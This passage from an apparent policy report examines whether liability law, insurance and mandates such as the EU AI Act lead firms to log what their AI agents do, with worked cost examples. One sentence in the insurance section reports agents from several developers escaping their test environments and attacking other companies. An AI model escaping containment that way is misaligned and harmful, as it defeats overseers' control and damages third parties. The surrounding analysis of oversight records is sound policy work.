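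In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times, asked for sanctions again. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They also say that OpenAI had to replace over a million of the 20 million sampled conversations, about 5%, because it kept deleting logs while the preservation order was in force. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to instruct the jury that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

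These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about them (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The request for sanctions still appeared unresolved in early November, when Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were also waiting for a ruling on whether the copying was fair use.

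Other firms could draw opposite lessons from the case. If the judge grants the sanctions, deleting logs after a lawsuit begins could hurt OpenAI more than the logs themselves would have. But a firm that has not yet been sued might decide to record less or delete its logs sooner, since a court can order it to hand over only what exists. The case concerns chat logs and copyright, not an agent's accident, but a deployer's lawyers could easily apply the same reasoning to agent traces.

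### Breach reports that lawyers prefer not to have

The best evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages record-keeping comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how a break-in happened. Firms often have a lawyer hire the investigators because US law can then protect their findings from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

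None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups". Many lawyers blamed recent rulings in breach cases involving the bank Capital One and the retailer Rutter's, which had made them doubt that courts would keep such reports confidential. One lawyer said that about 75% of incidents had led to a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most 25% did now.

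The lawyers were more willing to commission a report when it would make the client look good. Several said they would be unlikely to want one if the client had very poor security or was likely to be sued. One would ask for a full report only if the incident had affected nobody. This is close to what the negligence example in the liability models predicts, which is that keeping a record helps careful firms and hurts careless ones. As a result, there are fewest written lessons from the worst failures.

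Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of investigators' reports. If a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a later victim could use the list to show that the client had known about the other six. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, because technical advice is hard to convey in conversation and the employees who hear it may leave. IT departments also find it harder to get funding for a repair that nobody has recommended in writing.

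Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They recruited many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Some lawyers may also skip reports to save money, since firms that handle thousands of incidents a year follow a standard, low-cost process. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reaches compatible conclusions, but it is not independent confirmation because the two research teams overlap and both report 69 interviews.

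The study also examines written explanations of an incident, not the automatic logs behind them, so it doesn't show that firms switch off logging to avoid lawsuits. A firm could keep excellent traces of its AI agents and still tell its investigators not to write down what they find. Other staff, and other firms using the same model, would then learn little from the traces.

Weaker evidence suggests the same behaviour occurs before anything goes wrong. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports the study's finding that some lawyers tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, such as those with red warning labels. Courts rarely protect such documents. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to keep its 2013 and 2014 technology audits out of a breach lawsuit, the court refused because the audits were a normal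 part of the company's business. Courts would probably not protect routine agent logs either, so a firm that keeps them should expect its opponents in a lawsuit to see them.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration favours relying on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, believe this would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

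*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues in more detail that US tort law, the law of compensation for harm, needs only targeted changes. Developers are usually best placed to prevent harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards. Users should be responsible when they understand the risks, as when a doctor relies on a tool with a known error rate. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medicine. If a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a 40% chance of avoiding $100,000 of harm, some courts award $40,000, and Herbosch suggests doing the same for AI. But estimating the lost chance for an AI agent would probably require a trace, or at least data on how often similar agents fail.

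Existing negligence law could in principle penalise a failure to log. Under the Learned Hand test, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the earlier example, logging costs $30,000 a year and prevents $40,000 of expected harm, so a court could find the firm negligent for not logging. The firm would then owe outsiders the part of their losses that logs would have prevented, which averages $32,000 a year. If a firm that logs owes nothing, this firm would log only if it expected such claims to succeed more than about 69% of the time. That success rate would be hard to reach, because victims would have to prove, without logs, how much sooner logs would have stopped the agent.

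Herbosch accepts that, unless the law provides presumptions or something similar, victims will bear this burden and developers and users will have less incentive to be careful. This position is therefore less favourable to the status quo than the administration's. It also concerns present-day agents, and Herbosch allows that more capable ones may need deeper reforms.

Others doubt that courts can apply existing rules when several companies' agents work together. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that a coordinating agent may choose other companies' agents during a task, so no person has selected the combination that caused the harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. That would stop all three companies in the travel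 booking example from blaming the AI, but it would not show which of them caused the double charge. Srinivasan wants a legal duty to log every handoff between agents, an identity standard that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability.

Srinivasan asserts that these handoffs typically go unlogged but does not measure how often. The problem also stems partly from how the law is designed. If an injured person could recover full damages from any liable company, as under the EU directive, the companies would have to divide the damages among themselves, so each would have a reason to record its handoffs. The injured person would still need to show that at least one of the products was defective.

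The law is unsettled even when only one agent is involved. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. That uncertainty weakens any incentive to keep logs, since a firm cannot tell whether they would protect it.

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the new federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It warned against delay but did not specify the consequences. Such a demand puts pressure on firms that know about an incident, but a firm with poor records may not know it has anything to disclose. Better monitoring would give that firm more to report.

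### Trading immunity for records

A different approach, often called a safe harbour, is to protect firms from some lawsuits if they submit to audits or disclose information. For example, a 2025 bill by US Senator Cynthia Lummis would have shielded AI developers from certain claims if they published technical information about their models. Supporters can argue that firms will reveal more if the information can't be used against them.

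The earlier logging example shows when offering immunity to firms that log might work. With full immunity, a firm that logs pays only for the logging and its own remaining losses, a total of $42,000 a year. A firm that doesn't log pays $36,000 a year if injured people can prove its involvement 20% of the time, so it would turn the offer down. It would accept only if that chance were above 27.5%. Without immunity, the chance would have to be at least 75.5% for the firm to choose logging. The offer therefore makes logging much more attractive, but only to firms that already face a real threat of liability.

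People outside the firm give up their right to compensation, but logs reduce their harm by 40%, so as a group they gain only if they would otherwise have recovered less than 40% of their losses. In this example, immunity both gets the firm to log and leaves outsiders better off only if the chance of proving the firm's involvement without logs is between 27.5% and 40%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a safe harbour has to be designed carefully. One that protected firms for publishing general documents about a model, without requiring usable traces, would deny outsiders compensation and give them very little in return.

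Schwarcz and colleagues propose a narrower trade for cybersecurity. Investigators' reports and advice would stay confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but firms would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A firm could then discuss its mistakes in writing without having to disclose that discussion to its opponents in court, and victims could still use the evidence to hold it responsible. For AI agents, this might mean disclosing the trace but keeping engineers' advice on preventing the next failure confidential. This would help only if the firm had kept a trace, so the rule would also need a duty to log.

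Neither contracts nor national laws may exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person under the EU directive.

### When ignorance pays

As the liability models suggest, a firm benefits most from a record when its involvement is already obvious. When a trace would be the only evidence linking the firm to the harm, liability law gives the firm a reason not to keep one, unless it has a duty to log or a court would count the missing trace against it.

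The timing of legal duties makes this worse. A firm decides what its agents will record when it sets them up, but the US duty to preserve evidence begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable. If no other law requires logs, a US firm can comply with the rules on evidence by recording almost nothing until its first serious incident and preserving everything from then on, so those rules do little to discourage the delay described in the timing models.

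The EU directive should have more influence on developers of consumer products, because a developer without records will struggle to rebut a presumption. Its clearest penalty for a missing record applies only where another law already requires the product to keep logs, so much of its effect will depend on how many agents those laws cover.

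## Evidence from insurance: do insurers make firms keep better records?

Insurance could give firms a reason to keep records where liability law does not. An insurer that covers an AI agent's mistakes can require logs before selling a policy, charge less to firms that keep them, or refuse to pay a claim without them. Cyber insurers have used these methods to get more firms to adopt a few security measures, but there is little sign that they improved record-keeping. Insurers that sell AI coverage ask mainly about testing and governance, and most insurers have not said whether they cover AI.

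### What logs are worth to an insurer

Insurance can weaken a firm's reason to log, because people tend to take less care once someone else bears the loss (moral hazard). In the earlier logging example, logs save the firm $8,000 a year in its own losses. If a policy reimburses 80% of those losses and costs the same with or without logs, the firm keeps only $1,600 of that saving. Insurers can limit moral hazard by making the customer pay part of each loss or by tying the premium to the customer's precautions.

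Insurers also face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half the firms seeking cover have a 2% yearly chance of a $400,000 loss and half have an 8% chance. Expected claims are $8,000 a year for a safer firm and $32,000 for a riskier one. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge about $20,000 to cover claims. Many of the safer firms will then decline, and the price will rise towards $32,000. A safer firm could avoid the higher price by showing the insurer good records of how often its agent fails.

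An insurer also cares only about losses it would have to pay. The table applies this to the logging example. As before, injured people can prove the firm's involvement 20% of the time without logs and 80% with them. A legal presumption against firms without adequate records raises the rate without logs from 20% to 90%.

| What the policy covers | Expected yearly claims, no logs | Expected yearly claims, full logs | Most the insurer could take off the premium for logging |
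|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own losses | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Own losses and liability, no presumption | $36,000 | $50,400 | Nothing |
| Own losses and liability, with a presumption | $92,000 | $50,400 | $41,600 |

The insurance discount covers the $30,000 cost of logging only if the policy includes liability and the law presumes against firms without records. Without that presumption, an insurer that covers liability would rather the firm kept no logs. Insurance therefore passes on the incentive that liability law creates, whether that is to keep logs or to avoid keeping them.

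A cap on payouts weakens the incentive further. If the policy pays at most $500,000 of liability per incident, the largest discount under the presumption falls from $41,600 to $10,500. Like a judgment-proof firm, the insurer ignores harm beyond the most it would have to pay.

Insurers have another reason to want traces. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, and a trace might show that a supplier was at fault. But supplier contracts often leave little to recover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a deployer paid $20,000 in fees over that period and lost $400,000, its insurer could recover at most $20,000, even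 with a trace that proved the supplier was at fault.

### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue make the best-known case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers can often control risk better than governments, because insurers see losses across many customers and lose money when they misjudge risk. Two US examples give some support to this view. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that local governments still adopt its model codes. Car insurers also funded an institute whose crash tests have shaped car design for decades.

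Abraham and Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer can often protect itself more cheaply by excluding a risk, capping payouts or raising its price than by making customers safer. It also has trouble profiting from safety research, since competitors can copy what it learns. If an insurer spent $2,000,000 finding out which log fields reduce claims, then asked about those fields on its application form, rivals could copy the questions.

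Fire and car insurance are easier cases than insurance for AI agents. A fire leaves physical evidence, and an inspector can check whether a building has sprinklers. Checking an agent's logs is much harder, because the insurer has to test whether they contain the information needed to answer a question nobody has asked yet.

People who sell AI insurance tend to share Ben-Shahar and Logue's optimism. Rune Kvist, a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often enforce particular safety steps as a condition of certification. Trout (2026) also supports a role for insurers in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout now works at AIUC but finished the research before joining.

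### What cyber insurers asked for

Cyber insurance is the closest test of these arguments, and early application forms were not demanding. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. The forms covered the amount and type of data a firm held in detail, but included little about its technical systems. Some insurers charged a flat rate, while more sophisticated ones adjusted the premium for particular security controls. In 2017, Woods and colleagues compared 24 British and US application forms with two standard lists of security controls and found a gap between insurers' questions and recognised good practice. Firms also filled in these forms themselves, so the answers could be wrong if a firm did not know its own systems well.

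Heavy ransomware losses around 2020 and 2021 led insurers to raise premiums and press applicants to use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make it standard, though it dates their influence to the 2010s. Multifactor authentication was still missing or badly configured in most of the cases in Sophos' 2026 report, although some of those firms may have been uninsured.

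Insurers can enforce their requirements after a loss. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, its insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the firm's policy. Travelers alleged that the firm had misstated its use of multifactor authentication when it applied for the policy, and the firm agreed to the cancellation. Such cases give firms a strong reason to answer insurers' questions carefully, but Travelers checked the firm's answers only after the attack, too late to help prevent it.

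One study of claims does support logging. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Logging and monitoring were among the controls most closely linked to fewer incidents, though hardening (switching off unneeded functions and tightening settings) ranked first. Marsh McLennan sells both insurance and security advice, so it benefits if clients believe such controls matter. Firms with good logs may also be better run in general. And because the study groups logging with monitoring, it can't show whether keeping logs helps a firm if nobody reads them.

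Multifactor authentication is also much easier to require than good logs. An insurer can ask whether every remote login needs a second proof of identity, and a wrong answer is fairly easy to expose. If it asks whether a firm logs its agents' actions, the firm can truthfully say yes even if its logs record only "payment call: success."

Schwarcz and Wolff, who also worked on the interview study of breach lawyers, harshly criticised cyber insurance in 2025. According to CSIS's summary, they concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) extends their doubts to AI. CSIS is less consistent, writing both that underwriters' requirements determined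 what corporate security looked like in practice and that underwriters "priced risk without disciplining it". Both could be partly true if insurers enforced a few simple measures and neglected the rest.

Insurers may even have made records of breaches worse. They keep lists of approved lawyers to manage their customers' incidents, and the interview study found that such lawyers often discourage written reports. Having fewer reports limits the evidence against the customer, which may save the insurer money on that claim, but insurers also lose explanations that would help them price future policies.

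### Excluding AI, covering it or saying nothing

A September 2026 study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, while the largest group has "silent" policies that do neither (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). An AIUC report estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent policies (Rosanes 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells insurance that expressly covers AI, so it gains if silent policies look dangerous.

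Exclusions are spreading, but it is unclear how many are in force. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard form that excludes some harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that US state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard forms. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the standard forms, confirmed in July that it was considering more exclusions for AI agents.

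An exclusion can discourage a firm from recording what its agent did, because the insurer usually has to prove that the exclusion applies. If money goes missing and the firm has no trace, the insurer may struggle to show that an agent was responsible. A full trace could provide that proof and leave the firm without cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley's exclusion partly avoids this problem by barring claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The firm may then lose cover over an accusation alone, so it gains less from having no trace. But CSIS criticises this wording as excessive, since a claimant's lawyer could remove the firm's cover just by mentioning AI.

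Cyber insurers have been reviewing their policies since agents from several developers escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists MSIG, QBE and Beazley among them. The insurers have to decide, for example, whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker. In September, Beazley amended its existing cyber cover to expressly address AI-related events, through what it calls a clarifying endorsement. Beazley says this gives customers greater certainty (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026).

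These definitions could make traces valuable, as in the invoice case. The loss might count as a cyberattack if a fraudster hid instructions in the invoice, but as a professional error if the model misread a digit. A professional error would fall under a different policy, if any covered it. A firm that can't show which happened could end up in a dispute with two insurers.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The table draws on CSIS, on Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* for Armilla, and on aicentral's *The coverage gap* for QBE.

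| Insurer | What it covers | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs below an agreed level | Measured accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | Ongoing assessments of model quality |
| AIUC | AI agents, up to $50 million | Certification and outside tests every three months |
| QBE | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Proof of compliance with the Act's governance framework |
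| Beazley | AI-related events within its cyber policies | Answers to structured questions about AI governance |

These products reward firms for testing and documentation, which may prevent some losses. But most of this evidence shows how an agent usually performs rather than what it did on a particular day. A firm could prove that its payment agent is 99.5% accurate and still be unable to identify who approved a payment that went wrong.

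Some AI insurance is also unavailable to many deployers. AXA XL's AI endorsement covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use another company's service. CSIS explains that insurers find it easier to check a firm that controls its model. A deployer that uses a supplier's model may therefore be unable to get cover, partly because the supplier holds the records.

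### Whether any insurer requires agent logs

AIUC comes closest to requiring logs. It makes cover conditional on certification against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, and the 2025 version includes a control for logging model activity. This gives firms that want the cover a reason to keep some logs. But the control's inclusion does not establish that the logs must include approvals, that firms must keep them long enough to investigate a late complaint, or that AIUC would refuse a claim without them. AIUC earns money from the certificate and the policy, so it could lose sales by setting the standard too high.

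Whether other insurers make firms keep better records depends mostly on contracts that outsiders can't see. RAND found no standalone AI policies among those filed with US state regulators, and insurers often don't have to file the specialist policies they sell outside that system. The most detailed study of the market, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also relies mainly on insurers' public material. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions, and three people coded each combination. They treated a threat as covered if a product page named it, and the paper cautions that this measures what insurers claim to cover, not what they would pay. It also doesn't test which records a customer must keep.

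Underwriters are asking for more documents than they used to. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, lists records of bias tests and procedures for human oversight among their requests. A firm needs a log to show that a manager approved a large payment, because a written procedure shows only that approval was required. Halbreich, who represents policyholders, also warns that an insurer can treat statements about governance in an application as promises, and deny a claim if they prove untrue. A firm that told its insurer that a manager approves every payment would need approval records to defend its claim. It might keep those records, or make vaguer promises.

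In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market. It reported that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI, and that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. An insurer that doesn't know whether a customer uses agents is unlikely to reward that customer for logging what the agents do.

### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

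Little of the data on past losses concerns deployers. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database, and 249 lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation. Hinton reports that 599 of the incidents (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover everything else, including every mistake by a business's AI agent. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that the businesses brokers insure as deployers hardly appear in the data.

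One explanation is that the agents firms deploy have caused few serious losses so far. Commercial agents are new, and many work under close human supervision. A firm that has seen no losses in its industry has some reason to keep only limited logs.

The databases would also miss many losses that did occur, because firms can settle a mistaken payment privately, whereas a deepfake of a politician is public from the start. Lawsuits may underrepresent such losses too, since a customer may not know that an agent handled the account, while copyright owners have strong reasons to sue a wealthy developer. Counts of lawsuits also depend heavily on definitions. CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, over three times the RAND total, presumably because it uses a broader definition.

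Insurers' data have a similar gap. In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual Allianz survey, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says that insurers file many AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that firms often don't document their use of AI. Businesses may also be overestimating the risk.

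Other figures suggest, though only weakly, that some losses are going uncounted. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Each professional may have hundreds of customers, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of firms had losses. Verisk classed about 77% of AI incidents reported in 2025 as having a potential insurance impact, according to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026). A potential impact need not be an actual loss, and Verisk has an interest in the figure because its subsidiary writes the exclusion forms.

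### Prices need records, and records need prices

An insurer can't offer the right discount for logging until it knows how much logs reduce claims. It can learn this only from firms that keep logs, and many firms won't keep them without a discount. Li, an actuary, writes in *The new liability surface of AI agents* that two things make agents hard to insure, thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour. Proeve adds in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that firms won't share data they fear someone could use against them.

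A single insurer would also be slow to learn whether logs reduce losses. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, half of which keep full logs, and each firm has a 5% yearly chance of an incident. The insurer would see about 25 incidents a year in each group. If logs cut the average loss by 40% but losses vary widely (with a standard deviation twice the average), one year of claims couldn't reliably distinguish the benefit from chance. The insurer would need about 136 incidents in each group for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, which would take more than five years. By then, its customers would probably be using quite different agents.

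The insurer could speed this up by paying some customers to keep logs, but collecting 136 incidents from firms with logs would take about 2,720 firm-years. At $30,000 per firm-year, that would cost more than $80 million, and competitors could then use the result for free.

Pooling claims data is a more promising solution. Six insurers of that size could collect enough incidents in about a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, in which the AI governance research centre GovAI summarises the AIUC report, proposes shared incident data as part of a wider plan. It cites the Closed Claims Project as a precedent. In that project, begun in the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on settled malpractice claims to learn how patients were injured, and used the results to improve safety. But anaesthetists already kept detailed charts during operations. If a deployer's file contains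 only "payment call: success", combining it with 10,000 similar files won't explain the losses. Claims data also leaves out near misses.

Confidential reporting could capture near misses. CSIS recommends a voluntary AI incident database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on the system pilots use to report aviation mistakes. That system removes identifying details and gives people who report some protection from penalties. CSIS argues that most AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws because they don't show attackers how to exploit a system. That is reasonable for a hallucinated medical code, but a report on a successful prompt injection could give attackers a method to copy.

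Independent assessors could reduce distrust between firms and insurers. Proeve compares them to credit rating agencies, and CSIS wants governments to license organisations that verify AI systems against set standards. Connecticut plans a voluntary pilot from July 2027, in which verification would carry some weight as evidence in lawsuits. The idea came from the non-profit Fathom, which sponsored CSIS's research. An assessor could test whether a firm can reconstruct a random sample of its agents' payments, so that the insurer wouldn't need to see every trace. But if the firm chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient.

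A market for AI insurance may well develop, but it might not lead firms to keep better records. CSIS reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider fears about AI's insurability exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect a dedicated market to emerge as it did for cyber risks. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, succeeded as a product without making firms much safer. The AI market could similarly grow by capping payouts and charging high premiums, while its customers still kept sparse records. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect it.

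## Evidence from mandates: what happens when logging is required by law

A legal mandate can require firms to keep logs before an agent's first incident, whereas liability and insurance leave them free to decide what to record. The European Union's AI Act is the main mandate that will cover some AI agents, but its logging rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure their effect yet. The available evidence comes from older mandates. US federal agencies mostly missed their deadlines for better logs, data breach disclosure laws had modest effects, and a complete record of US share trading took over a decade to build.

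### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act). Others are intended for uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The table summarises the duties on logs, using the texts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

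| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents |

Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs but mostly leaves their contents open. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, track its performance after sale, and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

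For every other high-risk system, the developer has to judge which events are relevant. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out that the Act defines no format for recording an agent's session. They work at JFrog, a software company that would benefit from a standard like the one they propose. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not be enough where people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for a step, or from oversight that nobody carried out, and such logs can miss both.

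Six months of logs would cover the supplier's complaint after six weeks and the start of most intrusions in Mandiant's data, but not a product liability claim two or three years later. The Act requires longer retention where the system's purpose calls for it, but data protection law can require a shorter period. A firm only has to keep the logs it controls, so a deployer whose supplier hosts everything may have no logs to keep.

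These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, high-risk systems on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

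The exemption gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and to delay redesigns afterwards. Most agents change too often to stay exempt for long, but how long could depend heavily on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The Act's maximum fines also depend on firm size. A firm that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms the limit is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €30,000. In the earlier example, full logging costs the firm a net $22,000 a year. If a euro is worth a dollar, the start-up would log only if it expected at least a 73% chance of the maximum fine each year, while a 0.15% chance would be enough for a large firm facing a €15 million fine.

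### Agents outside the Act's logging rules

Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so an agent built only to pay invoices would normally fall outside the logging duties, however much money it moved. The same is true of agents that only book travel or sort email. Kainan and Hershman add that the duties do not automatically cover a coding agent used to build some other product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that transparency duties still apply to agents outside the high-risk categories. These include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and putting a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, but neither produces a record of what the agent did.

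General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because an office agent that pays invoices could also rank job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat them. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its developer limited its purpose and consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the developer's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft assesses agentic systems as a whole. That should stop a developer from escaping the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

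A developer can still avoid the logging duties by properly excluding high-risk uses. If a deployer then adapts the agent to rank applicants, the deployer takes on the developer's duties under the Act, including making the system capable of logging. The original developer would normally have to help by supplying documents and technical access, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The deployer could then be responsible for recording the behaviour of an agent whose inner workings it cannot see.

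### Federal agencies that missed their deadlines

The closest precedent for a general logging mandate is M-21-31, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in August 2021, after attackers had entered several US agencies through software from SolarWinds. It listed the events that agencies had to record and required them to keep most logs for 12 months in searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. Agencies had one year to reach a basic level of logging, 18 months to reach an intermediate level and two years to reach an advanced one.

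The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked compliance at 23 agencies in *Cybersecurity: Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). All 23 were required to reach the advanced level of logging by August 2023.

| Level reached by August 2023 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Advanced | 3 |
| Intermediate | 0 |
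| Basic | 3 |
| Below basic | 17 |

Agencies told the GAO that they lacked staff and had technical problems with logging. They also said that limits on sharing threat information affected their response to incidents more broadly. The deadline solved none of these problems. The memorandum did not threaten agencies with fines, so a mandate with penalties might do better.

The counts make the agencies look somewhat worse than they were, because an agency that had met only some of the basic requirements still ranked below basic. They also measure compliance with a list of requirements, not whether agencies caught more intruders. The State Department caught the 2023 Microsoft intrusion because it also searched the logs it kept.

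### Laws that require disclosure

Breach-notification laws work less directly. They require a firm to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data, which makes a breach more expensive and so gives the firm a reason to prevent one. California's law took effect in 2003, and the other US states followed at different times.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used those differences in timing. It compared identity thefts that consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a law, allowing for lasting differences between states and nationwide trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. This could mean that firms protected data better, or that people who were warned protected themselves, for instance by freezing their credit. The reports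 are also incomplete, since many victims do not complain or do not know how a thief got their data.

Murciano-Goroff tested the effect on firms more directly in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019). Old versions of web server software often lack security fixes, and outsiders can see which version a server runs. He tracked the versions that organisations used between 2000 and 2018 and compared organisations affected by new disclosure laws with others. The laws led organisations to run slightly newer software. Web servers are only one part of a firm's security, so the laws may have had effects he could not observe. Still, his result makes it more likely that some of the fall in identity theft came from people protecting themselves.

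A duty to disclose can also favor firms that detect fewer of their agents' failures. Suppose two firms, one with full traces and one with thin records, each have ten data leaks caused by their agents, and each disclosure costs $100,000. The firm with full traces discovers eight leaks and pays $800,000, while the one with thin records discovers two and pays $200,000. A disclosure law therefore works better alongside a duty to keep records.

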